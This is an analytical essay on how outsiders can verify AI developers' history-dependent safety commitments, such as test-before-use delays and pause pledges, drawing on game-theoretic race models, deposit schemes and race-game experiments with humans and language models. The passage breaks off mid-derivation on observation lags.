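# Verifying AI developers' history-dependent safety commitments across model generations

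## What makes a safety commitment depend on history

Companies that build the most capable AI models make public safety promises, such as to test a new model for dangerous abilities or to hold it back until they have adequate safeguards. An outsider can check some of these promises by examining the company's current model. Others concern the order and timing of the company's earlier actions, and even a thorough examination of the current model won't settle whether the company kept them. These history-dependent promises apply again to each model generation, meaning each newly trained frontier model that succeeds an earlier one from the same developer, released or not.

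Two developers, A and B, could hold identical models on 1 April, with the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), safeguards and test scores on file. Both had promised to test for dangerous abilities before letting their own staff use the model. A ran the tests in the first week of March and gave staff access in the second, while B gave staff access in the first week and ran the tests in the second. A kept the promise and B broke it, but an inspector who examines only the two models on 1 April will find no difference.

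For a week, B's staff worked with a model whose abilities nobody had measured. I think this probably matters more than most people would first assume, even though the model turned out to be fine. The risk that week was real, and B will train another model, which may not turn out to be fine.

Developers already have rules of this kind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in a model's life (research in sealed-off environments, use by employees, release to outsiders) and a safety review that a model must pass before it enters the next stage. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The documentation could look the same if someone wrote it a week after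 the run resumed.

### Snapshot rules and histories

Game theory already has a formal way to express this distinction. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. The state of the game is three numbers: each firm's capability, and a safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research can currently handle. A strategy may depend on the whole public history of play, but a *Markov* strategy depends only on the current state.

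The same split works for promises. Write $s_t$ for a developer's state at date $t$, meaning its present model and present safeguards. Write $h_t$ for its history: the dated sequence of its relevant acts up to $t$ (training, testing, internal use, release, changes to its rules), ending in $s_t$. A snapshot rule is a function of the state,

$$R(s_t) \in \{\text{kept}, \text{broken}\},$$

and a history-dependent commitment is a function of the history,

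$$C(h_t) \in \{\text{kept}, \text{broken}\},$$

such that at least two histories end in the same state and get different verdicts. Without that last condition every snapshot rule would count as history-dependent too, since the history includes the state. A and B are one such pair of histories.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can reach the same capability after taking different risks. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, each between zero (a pause) and one (full speed). Suppose capability and the safety threshold both start at zero, the threshold rises by half a unit a month, and the rival is far behind. A firm that develops at half speed for six months ends with capability 3, level with the threshold. A firm that develops at full speed for three months and then pauses for three also ends at 3, but it was 1.5 units above the threshold when it paused. In the model, disaster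 can happen only above the threshold, so the second firm was at risk throughout the six months and the first never was. At the end, the two firms would either both meet or both break a cap on present capability, but only the first would have kept a promise never to exceed half speed.

Adding the relevant part of the past to the state turns any history-dependent commitment into a snapshot rule. For example, if $s_t$ includes "days since training ended", an inspector can check a waiting period from the current state alone. This works mathematically, but in practice the check is only as reliable as whoever records that entry, which by default is the developer.

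### Four kinds of history-dependent commitment

The simplest history-dependent commitment is a delay counted from an earlier event. If training ended on date $T$ and the wait is $d$ days, then use on date $u$ complies only if $u \ge T + d$. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced a delay of this form in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic is to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to build the next one. Testing the model's abilities does not reveal either $T$ or $u$.

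An earlier result can also trigger a requirement. Meta's policy commits the company to stop development if it assesses a model as having reached the critical risk threshold and cannot mitigate the risk, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities.) If a test at date $\tau$ gave a result $r_\tau$ at or above the threshold $\theta$, the developer has a duty from $\tau$ until the safeguards are ready. An inspector who retests the model today and gets a score below $\theta$ learns very little about whether the duty arose earlier or what the developer did while it lasted.

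Some commitments use the previous model as the standard. A developer might promise that each new model will be at least as easy to monitor as the last, $m(M_n) \ge m(M_{n-1})$. To check this, a verifier needs the new model and either the old model or its score from a test that still measures the same thing. Small allowances also compound. If the promise tolerates a 5% decline per generation, a verifier who compares only adjacent generations could pass ten in a row while the measure falls by about 40%, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$.

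Restraint conditional on rivals' past restraint is the hardest of the four to verify, because it requires checking the rivals' history as well as the developer's own. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' commitments, has recommended promises of this kind for steps that would be costly and ineffective for one company alone. The company would commit to act if assured that all other frontier developers will too, and would explain how it could get that assurance. That explanation is easy to leave out. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on development that all developers would respect until monitoring methods reached some milestone. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it,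 or who would verify it.

### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Developers make many of these promises in a safety framework, a published policy that sets out when a model is too dangerous to train, use or release and what must happen then. Anthropic credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, and published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says that perhaps the most notable part of the policy was a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's capability outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. That commitment did not last in its original form. The reviewers in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) named Anthropic among four developers that had weakened or eliminated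 such pledges.

A week after Anthropic's policy came out, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) said that a good policy should name the dangerous capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections the developer needs, the tests that give early warning, and what the developer will do if capabilities get ahead of protections. The policy should also let key stakeholders verify that the developer is following it, and prevent rushed or opaque changes to its terms. Verification has therefore been called for since the first frameworks appeared. METR also suggests an escape clause in case incautious rivals keep scaling. After exhausting other avenues, a developer might in some scenarios keep scaling too, provided it tells its employees, its board and the authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe. Anyone judging whether a developer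 used that clause properly has to know what the rivals had done by then and what else the developer had tried.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They committed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to not develop or deploy a model at all in the extreme case, and to publish a framework by the next summit, in France. Four more companies joined later.

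The general name, "if-then commitment", came that September in a primer Holden Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and if needed the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. In Karnofsky's example, X, which he calls the tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y consists of one safeguard against users who try to extract such advice and another against terrorists who try to steal the weights.

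The first half of that formula is a snapshot rule, which can be checked by testing the model for X and looking for Y. The promise to delay depends on history, because a developer that kept training without the safeguards and installed them afterwards ends up with the same model and safeguards as one that paused until they were ready.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve companies in September 2026, with 43 different texts among them, counting revisions. METR compared the twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 and found that nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development.

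### Credible and verifiable

Trusting a history-dependent commitment raises two separate questions, whether it is credible and whether it is verifiable, and a commitment can be either without being the other. It is credible if the developer will still have reason to keep it when the time comes. It is verifiable if an outsider could establish a breach from evidence that the developer does not wholly control.

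METR found a promise to protect model weights from theft in eleven of the twelve frameworks. A company that has spent heavily on a model has its own reasons to keep this promise, since it does not want a competitor or a criminal to steal the model, though its protection may fall short of what a regulator would like. Outsiders, however, can see very little of that protection, and full disclosure would help thieves. The Seoul text exempts companies from publishing information where doing so would increase risk.

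A closer case is Anthropic's 2026 decision to delay training its next base model, which the company mentioned in the prospectus for its share listing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the schedule did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the actual one. Even this hostile commentary treats the delay as believable, which is decent evidence that a claim can be credible without being proven.

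The promise companies made in Seoul to publish a framework by the French summit was verifiable but not credible. Anyone could check online whether a signatory had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories that still had not done so after the summit, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The breach was public, and the companies evidently didn't have enough reason to avoid it.

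Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored the twelve frameworks and found the commitments too vague for readers to predict what a company would decide or to check whether it had done what it promised. The median score was about 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%, so much of the vagueness appears to be a choice.

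### What a verifier needs

A verifier here is anyone outside the developer's management who checks compliance, such as a regulator, an auditor, a rival or a watchdog group. Four conditions must hold for a verifier to reach a verdict on a history-dependent commitment and for that verdict to matter.

A safety commitment depends on history partly because whether a developer kept it depends on the text in force at the time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, four of them dated between February and May 2026, so a single training project could easily span several. A developer can also change the text in response to a result it governs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a model called Astra came near a critical threshold for cyberattack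 capability. If a framework doesn't specify whether the company is bound by the version from the day of the test or the day of the decision, it is unclear whether the company complied. Old versions can also be hard to get. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with changed wording under the same address or version label, and could not retrieve three other known versions.

The verifier also needs a complete, dated record of what the developer did. Completeness matters because many of these commitments are promises not to do something for a while. If the developer can leave out an entry that shows an early use, the other entries can't prove that it observed the waiting period, even if they are all genuine. Current practice falls far short of this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that self-reporting without external verification is the only accountability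 mechanism for frontier developers' voluntary commitments. Government involvement may not help outsiders either. Under the voluntary American scheme described in CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, companies give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, but neither side has to disclose even whether a given company took part.

Measurements have to be comparable across time and across companies. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for coordinated verification so that outsiders can check, compare and track commitments over time, but this is hard to do. Pachocki's proposal shows how an objective measure can mislead. He would base the common limits partly on log-perplexity, the average error a model makes in predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) of a text, where lower is better,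 and he expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. But Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 700. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, the first scores 0.70 and the second 0.50, so the second appears to be far past a limit that the first has only just reached. Measuring error per word or per character would correct for this, but someone has to specify the correction before the limit means anything.

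Last, a breach must have a consequence. The Seoul case shows that a breach can be established without one, but a verifier who can impose nothing has little influence over which records the developer keeps for the next generation. California's Senate Bill 53 provides some consequence. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes it as turning a patchwork of self-regulation into statutory duties with penalties. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, according to Tech.co's *California AI Bill Places New Requirements on Top Companies*. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. The statute holds each company to its own framework, which the company may change if it publishes the new text and a justification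 within thirty days, so a developer can also reduce its exposure by promising less.

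## When a developer has reason to keep the commitment

A developer can promise a pause in good faith and still be better off breaking the promise when the pause falls due. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that today's best plan includes a later step that will no longer be best when its date arrives. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) made the problem famous, and the committee that awarded Kydland and Prescott the Nobel Prize (2004) gave tax rates and monetary policy as examples. Flood relief is a simpler case. A government that wants to keep people off a flood plain can announce that it will never pay relief there. If people build anyway and the river floods, paying is the humane choice, so the promise can fail without anyone being greedy or dishonest. Anyone who foresees this will build. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* contrasts this kind of case-by-case judgement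 with a rule that fixes the response in advance, such as no relief under any circumstances.

Suppose a developer promises to pause if its next model fails a safety test. The promise immediately brings in 3 billion dollars because cautious customers sign up. The developer thinks the model has a one in four chance of failing. A pause would cost it 10 billion in lost business and save it 6 billion in expected accident losses. On the day of the promise, it expects to gain 3 − 0.25 × (10 − 6) = 2 billion, even if it intends to pause. But if the model fails, the developer already has the 3 billion, and pausing would cost it a net 4 billion.

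For the developer to have reason to keep its commitment, something has to make up that 4 billion, and California's fines are far too small. A much larger penalty could do it. So could the developer's need for credibility, since it will train more models and will want rivals, customers and regulators to believe its next promise.

### Threats that make a promise worth keeping

Rivals can put a price on a breach by means of a trigger strategy, which is a plan to cooperate until they observe a breach and to retaliate afterwards. Take two developers who choose, once per model generation, whether to hold back or race. In the scaling that Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, use for this kind of game, each player gets 0 if both race and $c$ (somewhere between 0 and 1) if both hold back, while a player who races alone gets 1. Let $\delta$ be the weight that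 a developer puts on the next generation relative to this one. Holding back forever is then worth

$$c + \delta c + \delta^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\delta}.$$

A developer that breaches the commitment gets 1 now and nothing afterwards, because its rival races from then on. This threat therefore deters a breach if $c \ge 1-\delta$. With $c = 0.5$, a developer has to value the next generation's payoff at least half as much as this one's.

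Under a general result known as the folk theorem, threats of this sort can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, provided that the game never ends and the players are patient enough (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026, *Test-then-Punish*). Cooperation is therefore possible but not guaranteed, because many other outcomes, including permanent racing, can be sustained too.

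A trigger also needs evidence that someone has cheated. Capitaine and colleagues study players who see only noisy evidence of cheating, as in anti-doping. Testers can't watch an athlete take a drug, so they track the athlete's biological markers over time and impose sanctions once clean behaviour becomes too unlikely an explanation. One test the paper designs runs continuously and keeps the chance of ever punishing an innocent player below a chosen limit, but it deters only players who cheat at a steady rate. Testing in batches deters any pattern of cheating but doesn't keep that limit. A false alarm between AI developers would be very harmful, because it would start a race between two companies that had both kept their commitments.

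### Racing and pacing under a common risk

The game above leaves out the reason for wanting a pause, which is that a disaster could ruin every developer at once. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Rivals may hold back without an agreement if they fear the same outcome, an idea for which Fudenberg and Koh cite Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, uses a two-firm model to show when profit-maximising firms would hold back without an enforceable agreement.

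As before, firm $i$'s capability $A_i$ is the sum of its past speeds, where full speed is 1. The safety threshold $X$ rises at a fixed speed $g$, which is less than 1. The distance that matters is

$$D = \max(A_1, A_2) - X,$$

which measures how far the leading firm has outrun safety. When $D$ is above zero, disaster arrives at a hazard rate $\lambda$ (the chance per unit of time, given that it hasn't happened yet), which may grow with $D$. Disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then firm $i$ earns profit at the rate $e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$, with $\alpha > \beta > 0$, so its own progress helps it more than the rival's progress hurts it. Firms discount future profit at rate $r$.

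Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means moving at speed $g$ along the threshold. Start both firms level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace forever, profits grow at rate $g(\alpha-\beta)$ and nothing goes wrong. If both race forever, profits grow faster, at $\alpha-\beta$, but the hazard applies throughout. Relative to a firm's starting profit, and with a constant hazard above the threshold, the two paths are worth

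$$P(0) = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad R(0) = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda}.$$

Now set $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $r = 3$ and $g = 0.5$. This gives $P(0) = 1/2.5 = 0.4$ and $R(0) = 1/(2+\lambda)$. These rates look enormous if a unit of time is a year. If it is ten years, firms discount at 30% a year, and a hazard of 0.7 is 7% a year. The same formula for profits also gives the payoffs when one firm races forever and the other paces forever:

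| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Race while the rival paces | Pace while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.526 | 0.294 |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.270 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 |

If both firms drop from full speed to the speed of safety, each loses $(1-g)\alpha$ of profit growth from its own slower progress and regains $(1-g)\beta$ because its rival has slowed too. The net cost to each is $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) = 0.5$, so slowing together is worthwhile when the hazard is above 0.5. A firm that slows alone regains nothing, so its cost is $(1-g)\alpha = 1.0$. It has reason to slow alone only if the hazard is above 1.0 and its own capability creates the risk.

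These are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's Theorem 1, which concerns strategies that depend only on the current state. At a hazard of 0.4, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone. No equilibrium keeps two level firms on the threshold forever, and both firms prefer the race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has a similar region, called Deadlock, at very low risk. A promise to pace isn't credible there, and better verification would only show that the firms were breaking it.

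At 0.7, the payoffs form a true prisoner's dilemma. Each firm would prefer to race while the other paces (0.455 against 0.400), but both lose if both race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the industry this way in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition acknowledging that no lab could slow down alone. In the model, where firms see and respond to each other's moves, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and which one the firms reach depends on what each expects of the other.

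At a hazard of 1.2, pacing is an equilibrium and racing everywhere isn't. Even if its rival never retaliated, a firm would get 0.370 by racing ahead, less than the 0.400 it gets by pacing, so restraint doesn't depend on the threat of retaliation. The three cases matter for verification because only the middle one gives a developer a reason to check what its rivals have been doing before it decides whether to keep its own promise.

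Where the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give the same value of $R(0)$, and the cutoffs stay the same. They also find that faster safety progress favours pacing. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.4, where only racing was possible before. Funding safety research can therefore make a promise more credible without changing its terms.

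The model treats the hazard as common knowledge, but real developers disagree about it a lot. A developer that believes the hazard is 0.4 will race against one that believes it is 0.7, and no threat from the more worried firm will change its mind. The firms in the model also care about disaster only because they would lose profits, so a developer that cared about everyone else's losses would pace more readily than the model predicts.

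A commitment to pace is also easier to keep for developers who make it early and while they are close together. Suppose the hazard is 0.7 and the firms are level but already above the threshold. While they wait for safety to catch up, their profits don't grow and they still face the hazard. Waiting and racing are equally valuable to them at a distance of about 0.035 above the threshold, which safety takes 0.07 units of time to cover, or roughly eight months if a unit is ten years. If the distance is greater, both firms prefer to keep racing. At a hazard of 1.2, they would wait up to about 22 months. A large lead can also discourage waiting. At a hazard of 0.7, a leader on the threshold will wait for its rival only if its lead is under about 0.1, or roughly a year of full-speed work, while at 1.2 it will wait whatever its lead.

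### What history-dependent threats add

So far the firms have looked only at the present state. Fudenberg and Koh also let them use the whole public history, and the natural candidate is a grim trigger: both pace as long as both always have, and both race forever after any departure. Their Proposition 3 covers hazards no higher than $(1-g)\alpha$, which is 1.0 in the example. In that range, permanent joint pacing from a level start on the threshold is an equilibrium outcome exactly when

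$$P(0) \ge R(0).$$

The condition holds at 0.7 because a firm that breaks the commitment gets 0.370 instead of 0.400. It fails at 0.4 because a firm can secure 0.417 by racing, whatever its rival does.

This is the same condition as before. Racing forever is already the worst thing that firms can credibly do to each other, and threatening it doesn't sustain pacing at any lower hazard than the state-based strategies can. The proof assumes that each firm sees the other's speed immediately, and a delay makes pacing harder to sustain.

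Theorem 2 covers every equilibrium, including those with elaborate histories. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff and

$$r + \lambda^{\text{eff}} > \frac{\alpha^2+\beta^2}{\alpha-\beta},$$

then two firms that start level on the threshold race forever in all of them. The right-hand side is 5 in the example, so at a hazard of 0.4 the discount rate would have to be above 4.6. At the actual rate of 3, the theorem leaves room for partial or temporary slowdowns, though Proposition 3 still rules out permanent pacing.

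The theorem also puts an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date, if $r > \alpha$ and $g > 0.5$. (In the example, $g$ is exactly 0.5, so the bound does not apply.) The argument starts from the payoff that a firm can guarantee itself by racing. A firm can then guarantee itself more by pausing at the threshold, because its rival also wants to survive and will take some care. Each improved guarantee supports a further one at an earlier date. Since no firm accepts less than it can guarantee, no equilibrium can be so risky that average profits fall below that level.

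Cooperation between firms does not guarantee safety. For a constant hazard in the middle region, with $r + \lambda < \alpha$, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium that leaves both firms better off than pacing does. The firms take turns at risky development, and each tolerates the other's turn because its own will come. Rivals who can enforce an agreement will enforce one that suits them, which need not be the commitment they announced.

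### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The threat to retaliate by racing is credible because, once a rival has broken away, the rival's capability sets the hazard, and a firm that stays behind bears the same risk for less profit. At a hazard of 0.7, a race lasting one unit of time carries a 50% chance of disaster ($1 - e^{-0.7}$), yet the firm still gets more by racing (0.370) than by pacing (0.270). A hazard high enough to make retaliation irrational is also high enough that a firm doesn't want to break away in the first place.

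A harder problem is that the parties may renegotiate. After a breach, both would still prefer pacing to racing, so they have reason to forgive and start again. A developer that expects forgiveness has less to fear from committing a breach. This is a serious objection to the grim trigger, but probably a weaker one to the state-based pacing strategy from Theorem 1, which already allows for forgiveness. Under that strategy, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits if its lead and its distance above the threshold are small enough. Both then pace again. The firm that fell behind gains from catching up and has no reason to give up that chance, so the parties have little to renegotiate.

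Salizzoni and colleagues look for gentler punishments in a different setting, a public goods game in which players pay into a common pot and everyone receives an equal share of the enlarged total. If everyone stops contributing after one player cheats, the players who didn't cheat suffer too, so the researchers let some of them keep contributing. This preserves part of the common benefit, but the cheat also shares in it, so the players need to put more money at stake beforehand to deter cheating.

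Real races have more than two developers. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart, two firms that observe each other perfectly stop no later than a certain technology level. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it and face the same choice, until a single firm remains and prefers to stop as well. This reasoning requires every firm to trust that the others are rational. If a rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops, low trust leads to racing until disaster in every equilibrium of the two-firm game, while intermediate trust allows either immediate stopping or endless racing. That trust is harder to establish with more rivals. If each rival is independently 95% likely to be rational, a developer with one rival can be 95% confident that it is rational, but a developer with five can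 be only 77% confident that all of them are.

Having more developers may also draw resources away from safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which raises the risk of doom if someone reaches artificial general intelligence. The firms in the model don't respond to each other over time, so the result shows only that triggers must counter a stronger incentive to favour speed when there are more developers, not that they fail to do so.

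### If one generation decides the race

Every threat so far works only if there is a later round in which to carry it out. Many people in the industry expect that some generation of models will settle the contest, perhaps by building its own successors faster than anyone else can follow. A developer has nothing to lose by breaking its promise in that generation. Its rivals know this, so good behaviour one generation earlier also goes unrewarded, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to the present. Salizzoni and colleagues give this as the standard argument for why cooperation fails in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

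Uncertainty about which generation will be decisive helps somewhat. Suppose a developer would give the next generation a weight of 0.9 if it were sure the race would continue, but thinks the present generation is decisive with probability $q$. The effective weight is then $\delta = 0.9(1-q)$. In the simple trigger game above, cooperation holds for $q$ up to 0.44 when $c = 0.5$, but only up to 0.11 when $c = 0.2$. These limits are too generous, because a decisive generation would increase the gain from breaking the commitment as well as shorten the future. A developer that publicly says the next model will be decisive makes its own promises less credible.

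Salizzoni and colleagues propose deposits to replace the incentive that future rounds would otherwise provide. After each round, a player may pay a sum to a neutral intermediary, who returns the total at the end unless that player was the first to deviate. Suppose two developers have exactly two generations left. In each generation, both earn 6 billion dollars if both hold back, one racing alone earns 10 billion, and both earn nothing if both race. Without deposits, each races in the last generation and therefore in the one before. If each deposits 5 billion after the first generation, racing in the last brings in an extra 4 billion but forfeits the 5 billion deposit. Racing in the first generation is worth 10 billion in total. If money received a generation later is worth 90% as much as money now, holding back is worth 6 − 5 + 0.9 × (6 + 5) = 10.9 billion, so both hold back throughout.

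The developers get their money back, and each loses only half a billion from the delay. The scheme needs only two or three rounds to work across a wide range of prisoner's dilemmas. The stake must be at least as large as the temptation in the last round, which is 4 billion here, regardless of how patient the developers are or how many rounds come before.

That minimum is the main difficulty with using deposits for AI. If a decisive generation is worth trillions to the winner, the stake has to be worth trillions too. Salizzoni and colleagues also consider capping each deposit at what the player earns in that round, but the scheme then fails if total earnings are less than the necessary stake. A company could post shares or computing capacity as collateral instead, but it is unclear what a forfeited share is worth to a company that expects to dominate the economy. The intermediary also has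 to observe what every player did, hold the money safely, and apply the refund rule fixed before play began. Deposits can therefore make a promise credible only if someone can verify it. Their clear advantage over retaliation is that taking a developer's money doesn't require anyone to race.

### How people and language models play the race

Experiments can supplement game theory's account of what players with known payoffs could do by showing what people actually do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed 338 participants playing a two-player race online. Each participant acted as a company that chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. Unsafe play also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against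 a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe play. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

Only the winner or tied winners risked losing everything they had earned. The chance of this was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe earn 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can each expect about 61 points when the maximum is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%.

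Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference, and people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. The prize may partly explain this. Against an opponent who is always safe, a single unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole 100-point prize and adds only about a tenth of the maximum risk. This strategy earns about 103 points on average at the 60% maximum and 99 at 90%, compared with 59 for staying safe. The temptation to take one small risk was therefore almost the same in both groups.

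The opponent's last move did predict unsafe play. When a player had just played safe in a level race, the odds that their next move would be unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely and players who were behind less safely, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker. People who opened with an unsafe move were also more likely to play unsafe later. All of these findings come from exploratory analysis after the main predictions had failed, and they are associations, since each move depends on everything before it. They fit many earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which people copy their opponent's last move.

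This is partly encouraging for trigger strategies. People do seem to respond to a breach, as the theory requires, without being told to. But copying can also spread unsafe play from one early mistake. In Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, where successful strategies spread, the best strategy depended on the maximum risk. Always playing unsafe did best at 10%, opening unsafe and then copying did best at 60%, and opening safe and then copying did best at 90%. Conditional players ended up safe only where the risk was high enough to make them start safe. Unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each player's unsafe choices in the experiment endangered only that player, so nobody had a reason to fear a rival's recklessness except as competition.

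Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ran from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and humans at 56%. GPT-5.4-nano's share, 54%, was close to the human one, but its sequences of moves were different. Pham and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict each next move. The opponent's previous action carried 48% of the predictive weight for humans and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap in the race mattered most for GPT-5-nano and the stated level of risk mattered most for two Gemini models. A threat to retaliate would have much less effect on models like these last three than on a typical human participant.

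Adding competitors gave no simple pattern either. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20% of the time when leading and 33% of the time when last. When the prompt gave its company a risk-loving executive, the order reversed, and it made unsafe moves 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

It is doubtful how much of this behavior counts as strategy. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its grasp of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race from earlier moves only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. A conditional strategy requires an accurate memory of the other side's moves. A player that loses track of the race can punish a rival that kept its promise or fail to punish one that broke it.

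## Work hidden between releases and evaluators who can see it

The players in those experiments saw every move their opponent made, but AI developers see much less of what their competitors do. The one event they can all observe is a release, and by then the developer has trained and tested the model and usually had its own staff working with it for some time. Promises about how fast to train, when to test or how long to wait before internal use all concern the period before release.

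Some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Staff used it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work (long tasks a model does on its own) and generating data. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company as calling Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, though the improvement was smaller than that from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview earlier in the year. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Anyone who judged the company's capabilities by its products that summer would have underestimated them, but probably not by much.

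The gap may have grown since then. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release the strongest. If the report is right, holding back the most dangerous models as a precaution gives outsiders less to examine, while the companies' own staff may go on using them.

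A slowdown in AI development can be as hard for outsiders to see as a speedup. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and settings for that kind of training) for several weeks on models it had not yet released. Customers had no access to those models, so a rival deciding whether to match the pause had little evidence of it beyond Anthropic's word.

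Developers also time much of what they publish to their releases. Anthropic issues a system card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests, each time it releases a model, so a model kept inside the company doesn't trigger one. In February 2026 it began publishing a separate Risk Report on its systems as a whole, and outsiders learned of Model 2 from the August edition. Reports of this kind shorten the observation lag, which is the time between an act inside a developer and when outsiders can see it. How much they shorten it depends on how often they appear.

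### How much delay pacing can survive

Fudenberg and Koh add an observation lag to their two-firm model. A firm's new capability stays internal for a fixed time $L$, and it earns nothing, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival until the firm deploys it. Each firm therefore knows its own work up to today but its rival's only up to $L$ ago.

Suppose both firms have been pacing, with their deployed models exactly at the safety threshold, and one of them secretly switches to full speed. After a time $L$, its first extra capability appears in public, and the rival notices and starts racing permanently. But the rival's deployed models keep improving at the pacing speed for another $L$, because they come from work it did before it noticed. In that time the cheat's lead in deployed capability grows to $(1-g)L$, and it stays there because both firms are now developing at full speed.

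Count time from the moment the extra capability first appears, and measure payoffs relative to the firm's profit at that moment. Breaking the commitment is then worth

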